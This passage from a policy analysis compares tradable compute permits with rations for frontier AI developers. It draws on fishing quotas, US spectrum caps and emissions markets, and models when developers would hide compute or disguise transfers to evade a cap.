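A regulator could try to give each large developer the number of permits it would end up with after trading. But Hahn points out that if this initial allocation is right, the existing firms have nothing to trade, so a reliable price is slow to emerge and newcomers struggle to find sellers. The regulator would also have to know what compute is worth to each developer.

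Letting developers save permits for later years would help a large seller and hurt a large buyer. In a numerical example that Montero reports, a firm that starts with all of the saved permits pushes the opening price up by 55% and raises the industry's total costs by 28%. A large firm that starts with none can push the opening price down by only about 4%, and total costs rise by 7%. It can't hold the price down because small firms know it will have to buy later, so they wait. So if developers could save permits, A would show less of the restraint that keeps it at 14.5 units.

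Hahn's model also leaves out competition for customers. If A sells the same service as B and C, it has an extra reason to buy permits or hold on to them, because higher permit prices raise its rivals' costs. Montero doubts that this would be easy to see in trading records. In his example, the large firm and its rivals start with equal shares and nobody trades, just as nobody would in a competitive market. But the large firm cuts its output, and customers and permit users both pay more. A regulator that watched only permit holdings could therefore miss the harm.

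The theory is weak for a market of only five large developers, with no group of small firms that take the price as given. Montero describes one model in which every trader is large. Buyers understate what they would pay and sellers overstate what they would accept, so fewer permits change hands than in an ideal market, though trade is still substantial. He adds that if firms could bid in more complicated ways, the model would probably have many possible outcomes, including the competitive one.

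### Rations can protect the leaders too

Rations would not necessarily be better, because they also need an initial allocation. If the government bases rations on past use and forbids trade, today's leaders keep their lead for as long as the rule lasts.

AI would look very different if a government had begun rationing compute in 2023 based on past use. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI had a clear technical lead and most of the market in September of that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in March 2023, so a ration based on compute used in 2022 would have given it nothing. Its model ranked among the top three within 17 months of its founding.

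Trade at least lets a newcomer buy permits. If a developer D joins the example, with the same uses for compute as B, the permit price in a competitive market rises from $6 million to $8.5 million, and D buys 7.5 units, as many as B keeps. Under a ration based on past use, D would get none, although its first unit is worth $20 million. But D needs about $64 million for the permits, which Musk could have paid and a university laboratory probably couldn't, so trade opens the market to rich newcomers more than to poor ones.

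Allocating permits by past use has another drawback. Hahn points out that, with pollution, firms that cleaned up early receive fewer permits than firms that didn't. Similarly, a developer that had limited its compute out of caution would get a smaller ration, and any developer that expected a cap would have a reason to buy more chips before it took effect.

Equal rations avoid these problems, but officials must then decide who counts as a developer. A small developer also may not want its full ration. When C sells six permits in the original example, it receives $36 million and gives up compute that would have earned it $21 million after costs. A ban on trade meant to protect C would therefore leave it $15 million worse off.

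But if the aim was for C to have the compute, the sale defeats it, as with Weitzman's ration tickets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* takes a similar view of a related scheme that would give every citizen a share of the income from capital. It argues that citizens must not be able to transfer or accumulate their shares, because otherwise the scheme would soon stop reducing inequality.

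A ban on selling rations wouldn't be enough to keep compute spread out. A developer that can't buy another company's ration can buy the company, hire its staff, or sign a partnership that gives it the use of the company's compute. The OECD warns that such hiring deals and partnerships can be too small for competition authorities to hear about in advance. A government would therefore have to control mergers and partnerships as well as permit sales, and if it can do that, it can probably also limit how many permits one company may hold.

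Rations limit concentration better than tradable permits if officials distribute them fairly evenly, admit newcomers promptly and block takeovers. Rations based on past use are probably worse than permits for everyone except the leading developers.

### Is it easier to oversee a few large developers?

Some concentration might help a regulator. With three developers instead of thirty, inspectors would have fewer training runs to follow and fewer records to check, and could get to know each company well. Three chief executives can agree on a safety rule more easily than thirty can. Each developer would also have fewer rivals close behind it, and so might feel less pressure to cut corners.

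Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI systems could do any mental work that people can do, market concentration would probably give the companies that control those systems more political and business power than any company has had before. They regard competition policy as a check on this power.

If one developer held most of the permits, oversight could weaken. A regulator can suspend the permits of a developer with 5% of the compute, and most of the public will hardly notice. Suspending the permits of a developer with 60% would cut off a large part of the economy, and because the developer knows this, the threat is less of a deterrent. The regulator also loses the chance to compare companies. If one of ten developers claims that a safety test is impossible to run, the regulator can check whether any of the other nine already run it. If there is only one developer, officials have to take its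 word or do the research themselves.

How much this matters depends on how capable AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that if AI has only minor economic effects, concentration in the AI market will be "a footnote in economic history". An undetected violation and an overly powerful developer are both much more dangerous if AI becomes very powerful.

Easier inspection is a limited argument for concentrating permits among a few developers, because inspectors can do much of their work in data centres, and few companies own those. The same five companies could own most of the world's AI compute whether they rented it to three developers or thirty, and inspectors could go to them to count chips or meter their use. Having fewer developers would mainly help inspectors judge what each training run is for and how safe the resulting model is. Governments could also manage that work by hiring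 more inspectors, which would be much easier than taking power back from a developer that already had most of the compute.

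## How far permits concentrated in fishing, spectrum and emissions

Iceland's fishing quotas show how hard it can be to take permits back from companies that have collected them. When the quotas became freely tradable in 1991, the ten largest companies held 24% of them. The ten largest now hold 57.7% and the twenty largest 76.8%, according to Matís' *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*. Iceland has limited each company's holdings since 1998, but companies have found ways around the limit. The US mobile phone industry also became more concentrated after the government dropped its limit on how much radio spectrum each company could hold. Emissions permits have mostly stayed spread out, because many companies need them and few would gain by keeping them from a rival.

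### Iceland before and after free trade

A fishing quota is a share of the total catch that the government allows each year. From 1984 to 1990, Iceland gave vessels quotas for cod and similar species based on what they had caught in 1980–83. According to ICSF (2021), the rules allowed little trade. Owners couldn't split a quota, and they could permanently remove it from a vessel only if the vessel was wrecked or sold abroad. The local council and unions had to approve any transfer that would reduce a municipality's total quota. Sales of quota shares were relatively rare.

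Concentration rose after those rules ended, but trade may not have caused all of it. Matís points to modern vessels and processing equipment that only larger companies can afford. These would have favoured large companies under the old rules too, since a company could presumably still grow by buying vessels with quota attached. The same uncertainty applies to Norway, which in 2004 began letting coastal cod fishers combine several vessels' quotas on one vessel. That change caused significant shifts in the industry, but some vessels would probably have left anyway as technology improved.

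*Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (Byrne, 2021) uses ownership records going back to 1991 to measure how concentrated quota was by company and by vessel. For cod, haddock and saithe, quota was much less concentrated by vessel than by company, because the largest companies spread theirs over several vessels. If companies had bought quota mainly to fill bigger and more efficient vessels, it would have been concentrated on a few vessels too. So the advantages of a larger vessel probably don't explain why these companies grew so big. Savings in processing or easier access to finance might.

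The fleet was also slow to shrink. Its total tonnage began to fall only around 2008, and its engine power was still higher in 2019 than in 1990. Owners could have left at a profit much earlier. In 1991–92 the quota was already worth 13% more than the book cost of the industry's fishing capital, and by 1997–98 it was worth more than twice as much. Byrne suggests that many owners held on because they expected the price to keep rising. Companies might likewise hold compute permits as an investment.

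### How companies got around Iceland's limit

No Icelandic company may hold more than 12% of all fishing quota, measured in cod-equivalents, which put different species on a common scale. In the 2025–26 fishing year, the largest holder, Brim, has 9.16% and Samherji has 8.58%, according to Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million*. But if one company owns less than half of another, the second company's quota doesn't count towards the first's limit.

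Suppose a company with 10% of all quota buys 49% of another company that also has 10%. Officially, it still holds 10%, but it would hold 14.9% if the regulator counted the second company's quota in proportion to the stake. Byrne reports that at least one company has had an interest in more quota than the limit allows because of minority stakes like this. A corporate deal in 2019 breached even the official limit, although the law gives companies six months to correct a breach.

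Iceland adopted the limit because legislators expected competition law to take effect only when holdings were far more concentrated than they considered acceptable, according to *Umsögn Samkeppniseftirlitsins* (2025), a submission by the country's competition authority, Samkeppniseftirlitið. Legislators also worried that existing companies could decide who entered the industry, because a newcomer has to buy one of them out.

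Enforcing the limit has been difficult. The Directorate of Fisheries has struggled to define when two companies are connected, and it lacks adequate legal powers to get the information it needs. The Directorate and the competition authority use different tests of control, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same companies. The Directorate's daily fines can't exceed one million krónur, or about $8,000.

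A bill sent to a parliamentary committee in 2025 would have counted part of a company's quota toward the holdings of any other company that owned at least 20% of it. Iceland's competition authority, Samkeppniseftirlitið, supported this but objected to a clause allowing punishment only for intentional violations that were serious or repeated. It wanted the Directorate of Fisheries to be able to fine companies up to 10% of their turnover. Matís says the proposal met substantial criticism and has gone no further.

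Byrne describes the limit as a ratchet, because a government can raise it much more easily than lower it. Iceland raised it in 2002, and concentration has since risen above the old limit. If quotas expired, the government could reset the limit each time it issued new ones, but Iceland's quotas are permanent.

### New Zealand's owners and fishers

New Zealand introduced tradable fishing quotas in 1986. *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, by Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle, covers 18 species caught near the coast and counts companies that share a director as one owner. For the 15 species of finfish, the number of owners fell by an average of 54% between 1986 and 2018.

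| Species | Owners in 1986 | Owners in 1996 | Owners in 2018 | Share of the four largest in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rig | 729 | 407 | 218 | 48% |
| School shark | 816 | 428 | 255 | 43% |
| Blue cod | 560 | 370 | 248 | 36% |
| Trevally | 452 | 277 | 172 | 73% |
| Snapper | 243 | 341 | 207 | 62% |

Across the 15 finfish species, about three fifths of the fall in the number of owners came in the first ten years. Te Ara's *Fishing industry* likewise says small owners often sold to bigger companies in the 1990s. The fall would have been larger if the government hadn't also given quota to 57 Māori organisations outside the market. Stewart and colleagues give the largest owners' shares only for 2018, so their figures don't show how much those shares grew.

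Quota ownership is unconcentrated for all 18 species under the US competition thresholds from 2010. Under the stricter US thresholds adopted in 2023, it would be moderately concentrated for ten of them. The five leading AI developers would start out more concentrated than the quota owners for any of these species. Their concentration would be equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized owners, compared with about seven for trevally, the species with the most concentrated ownership.

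Deep-sea fishing has the same tradable quotas but needs larger vessels that can stay at sea longer. The four largest owners hold more than 80% of the deep-sea quota for hoki and orange roughy. This suggests that the advantages of size matter at least as much as the right to trade, though large companies may have led deep-sea fishing before trading began. The holding limit for these two species is 45%, so three companies could own all of the quota without exceeding it.

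Leasing lets many small fishers stay in business without owning quota. Each year, quota owners receive an entitlement to catch a set amount of fish, which they can sell separately from the quota. The four largest fish-buying companies own an average of 38% of the quota for each finfish species but catch only 12.6% of the fish. They sell much of their entitlement to independent fishers, who then sell them the fish, so the four companies buy 63% of the catch. An average of 193 fishers still catch each species.

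So control can be more concentrated than either ownership or use. New Zealand doesn't limit how much yearly catch entitlement a company may collect, and newcomers can struggle to buy any because owners prefer fishers they already work with. Cloud companies are in a similar position with compute, since they own chips that many smaller developers rely on. A developer may care more about how many companies will lease it permits than about how many own them.

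A company can also gain power by holding quota for a minor species. Fishers often catch several species at once and need entitlement for each. If they lack it for one, they pay a fee that can make the whole catch unprofitable. Stewart and colleagues give the example of elephant fish in one area, where a large holder of entitlement could influence who could fish for other species. If a compute regulator issued a separate permit for the largest training runs, a company that held most of these permits could gain similar power over developers that had plenty of ordinary compute.

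Some companies ask to exceed the limits on how much quota they can hold. The Fiordland Lobster Company applied to hold up to 20% of the rock lobster quota in certain areas, double the usual limit. The New Zealand Sport Fishing Council opposed the application in *Exemption from quota aggregation limits* (2016).

### Alaska's restrictions on buyers

Alaska's halibut fishery introduced tradable quotas in 1995 with much tighter rules. Only the original recipients and people with more than 150 days' experience as crew in a US fishery could buy quota, and fishers could combine small holdings only within limits (Knapp, *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*). The programme also set low limits on total holdings and restricted transfers by vessel size (DiCosimo, *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*).

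Even so, the number of holders soon fell from about 5,500 to 4,420. Only about 14% of the quota had changed hands by then, so the people who left must have held, on average, at most about 70% of the mean holding. The rules controlled who could buy but didn't stop small owners from selling.

The programme let original recipients hire a skipper to fish their quota, and many did this instead of selling. Some became absentee owners with only a nominal stake in the vessel.

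Permits can concentrate even when companies have little to gain from shutting out rivals. In Iceland and New Zealand, fishing permits ended up with fewer owners, although one boat rarely gains much by keeping another in port because each sells only a small part of the catch.

### The American limit on spectrum

Mobile phone companies are much more like AI developers in this respect, because a carrier that can't get spectrum can't compete for customers. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that no company could hold more than 45 megahertz (MHz) of mobile spectrum in any one area. The limit applied to about 180 MHz, so each area had to have at least four holders. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review* gives the aim as avoiding "excessive concentration of licenses".

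The FCC reviewed the limit in 1999 and kept it. Carriers with older cellular licences still had more than 80% of the national market, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC KEEPS SPECTRUM CAP FOR URBAN MARKETS*. Two years later, the FCC voted to raise the limit to 55 MHz at once and abolish it in January 2003, according to Nobel (2001), *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*. Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had already reached 45 MHz in several markets, so the old limit kept them from acquiring more spectrum there.

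eWeek's *Tipping the FCCs Cap* describes a report, commissioned by Verizon, which argued that the limit didn't determine how many carriers competed in each market because some managed with less than 45 MHz. But a limit can still matter if it restricts only the largest companies. They are the ones most likely to buy out the others.

Converge Digest's *FCC Sees Very Healthy Competition in Wireless* (2003) reported that the FCC still considered the mobile wireless industry fundamentally competitive in June 2003. eWeek's *FCC Doesn't Call Mobile Wireless Industry Competitive* reported that the standard index of concentration had risen by 32% by the end of 2008, which is roughly how much it would rise if a market went from four equal-sized carriers to three. The index is based on carriers' shares of customers, not their shares of spectrum.

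Mergers explain much of this. Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004, and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005. The old limit would have forced a merged company to sell spectrum wherever it went over 55 MHz, which would have made large mergers less attractive. But carriers also had good reasons to merge unrelated to the limit, since a larger carrier can spread the cost of a national network over more customers. No similar American market kept the limit, so nobody can say how much of the 32% came from removing it.

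The FCC replaced the limit with a case-by-case review. It looks closely at any purchase that would leave one company with more than about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area, but can still approve it. The industry kept consolidating, and T-Mobile's merger with Sprint in 2020 left only three national carriers.

Counting all spectrum together also hid how few carriers held most of the spectrum below 1 gigahertz, where signals travel further and pass through walls more easily. In 2014 the FCC decided to give holdings of this low-frequency spectrum extra weight in its reviews and to reserve some of it in the next auction for carriers that had little. T-Mobile became the largest buyer. It was already a large company, but the purchase made it a stronger competitor to AT&T and Verizon.

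### Discounts for small bidders

The FCC had earlier tried to help much smaller companies. In 1996 it auctioned a block of licences reserved for them, gave small bidders a 25% discount and let winners pay over ten years. NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7 billion, couldn't pay and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licences back, but the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in 2003. Much of the spectrum sat unused while the case went on. NextWave then sold licences to Cingular, and Verizon Wireless later bought the company.

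Letting NextWave pay later encouraged it to gamble, because it could sell the licences at a profit if they rose in value and default if they fell. The reserved block kept large carriers out of the auction but didn't stop them from getting the licences afterwards.

In a later auction, which ended in 2015, two companies that claimed to be very small won licences for $13.3 billion, before discounts of $3.3 billion. Dish, a large satellite television company, owned 85% of each. The FCC refused the discounts because it concluded that Dish controlled both companies.

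Che and colleagues' model supports giving cheap permits to developers that have trouble raising money. The Dish case shows how hard it can be to identify them. A small AI developer backed by a large cloud company might be short of money, or it might be bidding on its investor's behalf. As in Iceland, the regulator has to find out who controls each company.

### Why emissions permits stayed more widely spread

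The American sulphur dioxide programme began in 1995 and initially covered 110 power plants. Most companies received permits free, based on their past fuel use. Some large utilities received many, but no buyer came to dominate the market.

A utility would usually have gained nothing by denying permits to another. Most utilities were regulated monopolies in their own areas, so one in Ohio wouldn't have won customers by leaving one in Georgia short. If permits became expensive, utilities could also switch to low-sulphur coal or install equipment to clean their exhaust. The government held back a few per cent of the permits each year to auction, so newcomers didn't have to rely on existing companies for them.

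The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, covers an even wider range of buyers. More than 10,000 sites have taken part, including power stations, steelworks and cement plants. A company that wanted to corner the market would have to outbid businesses in many industries, most of which it doesn't compete with. Even so, the economist Beat Hintermann has argued that some large electricity companies had reason to push up the permit price in the market's early years, because they received many permits free and could charge more for electricity.

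Stronger evidence of manipulation comes from RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxide and sulphur oxide permits in the Los Angeles area. It opened in 1994 with nearly 400 sites. During California's electricity crisis in 2000, power plants ran much harder than usual and needed far more permits, and the price of nitrogen oxide permits rose about tenfold. Charles Kolstad and Frank Wolak argued in 2003 that some electricity producers had deliberately paid more than necessary for permits, because higher costs helped them justify higher electricity prices. The regulator removed the large power plants from the market in 2001.

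A permit market can have hundreds of participants and still be vulnerable when a few of them urgently need permits and have power in another market. A market for compute permits could have a similar problem if several leading developers tried to train new models at the same time.

### Which market is most like frontier AI

| Market | Typical number of holders | Gain from shutting out a rival | Advantages of size | Speed of change |
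|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas | Dozens to thousands | Usually small | Modest near the coast, large in deep-sea fishing | Slow |
| US mobile spectrum | A handful in each area | Large | Large | Fast |
| Emissions permits | Hundreds to thousands of sites | Usually small | Little effect on who buys permits | Mostly slow |
| Compute, leading developers only | About five | Possibly large | Large for training | Very fast |

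US spectrum is the closest match if a cap covers only the leading AI developers. In both cases, a few companies compete for the same customers, each needs a large amount of the scarce input, and a bigger company can spread its fixed costs more widely. While the US limited how much spectrum each carrier could hold, the largest carriers bought up to the limit, and after it ended they grew through mergers. Well-funded AI developers would probably do the same with permits.

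Spectrum differs from compute in two ways. Spectrum licences cover particular areas, so a new carrier could start in one city, while a developer needs enough compute to train a competitive model before it can serve anyone. The FCC also kept releasing more spectrum, which gave smaller carriers new chances to buy. Under a fixed compute cap, smaller developers would have to buy from existing holders, as newcomers to Icelandic fishing do.

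If the cap covered all AI compute, fishing would be a better comparison at first, because there would be many holders and much of the compute would be leased. But by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using a larger share of the world's AI compute than Brim has of Iceland's fish, and concentration could rise much faster than it did in Icelandic fishing. Iceland's ten largest fishing companies took about 35 years to increase their share by 34 percentage points. On Epoch AI's rough projection, OpenAI and Anthropic could together gain 20 points in two and a half years, even without permits.

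## Would a ban on trading push developers to acquire compute covertly?

A ban on trading could stop OpenAI from buying smaller developers' quotas, but OpenAI would want the compute just as much. It could acquire compute covertly, for example by hiding chips in an unregistered data centre, which would break the cap. Or it could use another company's quota under cover of something lawful, such as a joint venture. This kind of covert transfer would evade the ban without changing the total amount of compute in use.

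### When hiding compute pays

When a developer can't buy quota, it gains from hiding a unit of compute if the unit's shadow value is higher than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that inspectors find the unit multiplied by what the developer would then lose, so a one in ten chance of losing $200 million comes to $20 million. Any extra cost of getting a chip secretly also deters the developer and can be added to the expected penalty.

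Suppose three developers each have a quota of 10 units. The table shows how much one more unit is worth to each developer when it already has x units, in millions of dollars after paying for the chips.

| Developer | Worth of the next unit | Shadow value at a quota of 10 | Units after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 − x | 30 | 22 |
| Middle | 25 − x | 15 | 7 |
| Small | 19 − x | 9 | 1 |

If the developers can trade, permits cost $18 million each, because at that price they want exactly 30 units in total. Nobody then gains more than $18 million by hiding a unit, so an expected penalty of $20 million per unit prevents all evasion. Under a ban, the large developer hides ten units despite the same penalty, because it keeps going until the next unit is worth no more than $20 million.

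If the expected penalty is $16 million, the large developer hides 14 units under a ban. With trade, the permit price can't rise above $16 million, because developers would hide a unit rather than pay more for a permit. At that price the developers want 36 units, so they hide six.

| Expected penalty per hidden unit | Hidden units with rations | Hidden units with permits |
|---|---|---|
| $32 million | 0 | 0 |
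| $20 million | 10 | 0 |
| $16 million | 14 | 6 |
| $12 million | 21 | 18 |
| $8 million | 30 | 30 |

So a ban on trading increases evasion when penalties are moderate. Whether or not trading is allowed, no developers cheat if penalties are very high, and all of them do if penalties are very low.

Trade never increases the total in this example, and this would hold even if the lines weren't straight, as long as every developer faced the same constant penalty per hidden unit. Suppose each unit cost $16 million more to use. The large developer would want 14 units above its quota, the middle one would want one below its quota, and the small one seven below. With trade, the large developer buys those eight spare permits and hides six units. Without trade, it hides all 14. *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement* (Keeler, 1990) proves the equivalent result for pollution.

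But trade gives the two smaller developers more reason to cheat. If the small developer hides a unit of compute, it can run its work there and sell the permit it would otherwise have needed. The hidden unit is worth $18 million to it with trade, compared with $9 million under a ban. For the middle developer, the value rises from $15 million under a ban to $18 million with trade.

### How trade could make evasion worse

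Small amounts of compute, such as a few racks of chips in an office building, are probably easier to hide than large ones. *Certified Safe* (2024) considered unsanctioned training perhaps the least worrying form of evasion, because only a few data centres could handle a frontier model and officials could audit those.

Suppose each developer can hide three units at an expected penalty of $11 million each, but a fourth would be so conspicuous that its expected penalty is $40 million. Under a ban, the large and middle developers hide three units each and the small one hides none. With trade, permits cost $15 million and all three developers hide three units, so the number of hidden units rises from six to nine. Keeler finds that trade can have this effect when the penalty for each further unit rises slowly at first and then more steeply.

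If the penalty rises steadily instead, trade reduces the total amount of hidden compute but leads more developers to cheat. Suppose the penalty starts at $16 million and rises by $1 million with each unit a developer hides. Under a ban, the large developer hides seven units and the others obey. With trade, all three hide one unit each. A regulator who wants few lawbreakers might prefer the ban, while one who fears a secret training run would prefer trade, because no single developer then hides much compute.

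Trade can also shift evasion to whichever developer finds it easiest. Suppose the small developer runs its chips somewhere inspectors rarely visit, so its expected penalty is $12 million, while the other two face $35 million. Under a ban on trading, nobody cheats, because the small developer has little use for more compute. With trade, it sells all ten of its permits at $17.5 million each and secretly runs seven units of compute.

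Fines may not solve this, because a company can't pay more than it has. Raising a fine from $50 million to $300 million makes no difference to a start-up that has only $50 million. A legal maximum creates a similar problem with rich developers, because once a violation brings the maximum fine, hiding more compute doesn't increase it. Keeler shows that when the penalty for each further unit falls in this way, a firm with permits will either comply fully or sell all its permits and operate without any.

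A regulator could threaten to withhold compute instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on accepting oversight. In the example, losing a full year's ration would cost the large developer $350 million and the small one $140 million, so the penalty grows with what compute is worth to the offender. Exclusion from a permit market would cost them more, $422 million and about $181 million, because they would also lose the gains from trading. The threat of losing compute would work even on a start-up that has no money, because it would still have a quota to lose.

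Trade might also make ownership records harder to audit, since a chip's lawful user could change from week to week. In the example, complete compliance requires an expected penalty of $30 million per unit under a ban and $18 million with trade. If the penalty for each discovered unit is $300 million, inspectors have to find 10% of hidden units under a ban but only 6% with trade. Trade could therefore make inspectors 40% less effective before it lost its advantage. A register that recorded every transfer would probably keep the loss of effectiveness well below that, though a market in hourly leases would be harder to track.

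### Why better rations would not remove the temptation

Officials could give the three developers rations of 22, 7 and 1 from the start. Each developer's shadow value would then be $18 million, and a ban would create no more temptation to acquire compute covertly than trade would. But the large developer would have 73% of the compute, the same share it would have in the market. A ban meant to keep compute away from the developers that would pay most for it will leave them with higher shadow values than the rest, and that difference gives them a reason to break the ban.

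Fitted rations would also go out of date. Suppose the middle developer launches a popular product that makes every unit worth $12 million more to it. Its shadow value at a ration of seven units would rise to $30 million. With trade, the permit price would rise only to $22 million, because the other developers would sell it some of their permits. Officials could revise the rations, but developers would have the same reason as the wartime agencies to exaggerate their needs.

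With trading, the regulator can use the permit price to judge how strongly developers are tempted to acquire compute covertly. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with a Self-Reporting Requirement*, consider tying penalties to this price. A fine of 20 times the price would deter cheating whenever inspectors found more than 5% of violations, even if the price changed. Under a ban on trading, the regulator could not set fines this way because there would be no permit price.

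### Cheating in a market with few developers

*Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant* (Malik, 1990) shows how one firm's cheating affects the others. A firm cheats if the expected fine for a first small violation is below the permit price. A firm that cheats needs fewer permits, so cheating usually lowers the price, as it did in the example when the penalty was $16 million. Developers that obey the rules then buy permits more cheaply and use more compute than they would if everyone obeyed.

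With about five leading AI developers, the permit market would be small enough for one enforcement case to disrupt it. If inspectors catch a large developer and it decides to comply from then on, it has to buy permits quickly, which raises the price for everybody. Malik points out that the other firms may all have to adjust what they do.

Even when some developers cheat, a market can still allocate permits to those that value them most, as long as the chance of an audit is fixed or depends only on the size of the violation. But if inspectors visit larger data centres more often, a developer that is hiding some compute has an extra reason to keep its sites small, even if more compute would be worth more to it than to anyone else.

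A hidden unit of compute may also be worth more to a large developer than the price of a permit. If the large developer in the example knows that buying permits pushes up the price, it stops at 19 units instead of 22. The price is then $16.5 million, but one more unit is worth $21 million to the developer. Hiding a unit would give it the compute without raising the price of its other permits. With an expected penalty of $20 million, it would hide two units, compared with none in a perfectly competitive market and ten under a ban.

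Chavez and Stranlund (2003) note that the initial allocation to a firm with market power also affects every firm's compliance, so the regulator could reduce cheating by choosing that allocation well. Malik (2001), in *Further Results on Permit Markets with Market Power and Cheating*, shows that some cheating can benefit society because it offsets the harm done by a firm with market power. That argument is weak if the cap exists to keep AI safe, because extra compute is what the regulator is trying to prevent.

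### Whom to inspect

Under a ban, inspectors should concentrate on the developers with the highest shadow values. If the five leading developers had equal rations, OpenAI would be an obvious target because it has been using far more than an equal share. SpaceXAI has been using less than an equal share, so it would have little reason to acquire compute covertly.

With trade, the regulator needs to watch SpaceXAI too, because it could sell permits and make up the lost compute with hidden chips. Stranlund and Dhanda's *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System* shows that in a competitive market, a firm's violations don't depend on its technology or on how many permits it initially received. Each firm keeps cheating until the expected penalty for one more violation equals the permit price, which is the same for every firm. If penalties and inspection costs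 are also the same across firms, the regulator gets the most compliance for its budget by inspecting all firms equally often.

If a developer found an algorithm that halved the compute it needs, it would hide less compute under a ban on trading, because extra compute would be worth less to it. If trading were allowed, it would sell the permits it no longer needed and hide as much compute as before.

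Inspecting every developer at the same rate needn't require more visits than setting a different rate for each. Suppose inspectors find all hidden compute when they visit, and the penalty is $100 million per hidden unit. To prevent all cheating under a ban on trading, the yearly chance of a visit has to be 30% for the large developer, 15% for the middle one and 9% for the small one. With trade, it has to be 18% for each. Either way, inspectors make an average of 0.54 visits a year in total. But under a ban, officials can use the three different rates only if they know which developer is which. Otherwise they have to inspect all three at the 30% rate, which takes an average of 0.9 visits a year.

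The costs are equal only because the value of an extra unit falls at the same steady rate for each developer. If every unit were worth $30 million to the large developer, however many it had, as might happen with strong economies of scale, the permit price would be $30 million. The regulator would then have to inspect all three developers at the 30% rate, while targeted inspection under a ban would still take only 0.54 visits. Stranlund and Dhanda cite Malik (1992) as finding that permits can cost more to enforce than uniform limits. Chavez, Villena and Stranlund (2008) compare the cost of enforcing permits with that of enforcing limits set separately for each firm. A regulator that knows its developers well therefore has a better case for a ban than one that doesn't.

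If developers can trade permits, inspecting one developer more closely also gives the others more reason to cheat, because the inspected developer will buy permits, which raises the permit price. Under a ban, closer inspection of one developer doesn't affect the others in this way.

### What students did when they could cheat

*A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested much of this theory on students at the University of Massachusetts. In the trading sessions, 176 students played in 36 groups of eight, some of them more than once. They earned money by producing units of an imaginary good and needed a permit for each unit. Half the players earned 17 experimental dollars for their first unit and a dollar less for each further unit. The other half earned 16 for their first unit and two dollars less for each further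 unit.

Players could produce without permits, but the computer audited each of them with a known probability of 35% or 70%. It fined those it caught, and the fine per unit rose with the size of the violation. In other sessions, Murphy and Stranlund banned trading and kept everything else the same. They ran eight combinations of permit supply and enforcement, each with and without trading.

| Average violation per player per round, across the eight combinations | With trade | Without trade |
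|---|---|---|
| Players who earned more from production | 1.9 units | 2.7 units |
| Players who earned less from production | 1.2 units | 0.7 units |
| All players | 1.6 units | 1.7 units |

As in the three-developer example, trade reduced cheating by the players who had most use for extra production and increased it among the rest. Total cheating fell by so little that the difference could be chance. Murphy and Stranlund's theory also predicted only a modest fall, because fines rose with each further violation. In one of the eight combinations, with plentiful permits and the weakest enforcement, players cheated more with trade than without it.

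The results also support different inspection policies under the two rules. Without trade, high-earning players responded significantly more to tougher enforcement than low-earning players did in six of the eight comparisons where the theory predicted this. With trade, Murphy and Stranlund found no significant difference in how the two groups responded.

Contrary to the theory, players who were likely to buy permits cheated more than those who were likely to sell, by about 0.65 units a round, regardless of which group earned more from production. This may be because people are reluctant to part with permits they already have, but Murphy and Stranlund hesitated to draw that conclusion because they hadn't designed the experiment to test it. Inspectors who want to catch the biggest cheats might therefore look at buyers first, though there's no good evidence that this would reduce total cheating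 more than looking at sellers.

Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, measured how enforcement affects violations both directly and through the permit price. The paper covers 27 groups, apparently from the same sessions, since the average prices match to the cent. Moving from weak to medium enforcement directly reduced violations by 1.69 units per player, but it also raised the permit price by $2.56, which increased violations by 0.31 units per player. The price rise therefore cancelled 18% of the direct effect, much less than the 58% that the theory predicted. It cancelled a larger share of the direct effect on whether players cheated at all, averaging 43%.

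These experiments are better evidence about the direction of each effect than about its size. The students typically earned about $14, knew the exact chance of an audit and couldn't hide anything once the computer chose them for one. An AI developer would have far more at stake, would have to guess its chance of being caught and could spend a lot of money on reducing it.

### Could a regulator stop developers from selling rations?

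If a ration covers the chips a company holds, cloud services are the easiest way to transfer it. If it covers use instead, the cloud provider has to count each job against the customer's ration, which it can do from its billing records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) says that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, so a large customer is rarely anonymous.

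Billing records show who pays for a job but not who benefits from it. A small developer could use its own ration to train a model that a large developer had ordered, then sell it the finished model. A large developer could also pay a rival to generate millions of worked examples with its model, then train its own model on them. In both cases the large developer would benefit from someone else's compute without renting a chip. A regulator could ban such deals, but they look much like ordinary contract research and sales of AI services. Mergers and joint ventures raise the same difficulty, and the Icelandic fishing companies used minority stakes to get around a limit without technically breaking it.

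So a regulator could probably make transfers of rations expensive, but not impossible. Even expensive transfers reduce the pressure to hide compute. In the earlier example of three developers under a ban, the expected penalty is $20 million for each hidden unit. If a disguised transfer costs $6 million a unit in legal fees, inconvenience and risk, the large developer will pay a seller up to $14 million a unit rather than risk the penalty. The small developer sells five units at that price, and the middle one sells none because its units are worth at least $15 million to it. The large developer then hides five units instead of ten.

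If the regulator cracked down only on disguised transfers, the large developer would go back to hiding ten. A regulator that cares mostly about the total might therefore tolerate some transfers, but one that wants small developers to have the compute can't tolerate them and will also need stronger penalties for hidden chips.

A disguised transfer, unlike an open sale, would also mislead safety inspectors. The official records would list the small developer as running the job, even though the large one had chosen what to train and would keep the model. Inspectors would question the wrong company and might never learn that the large developer had the model.

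## What smuggling and evasion under existing limits show

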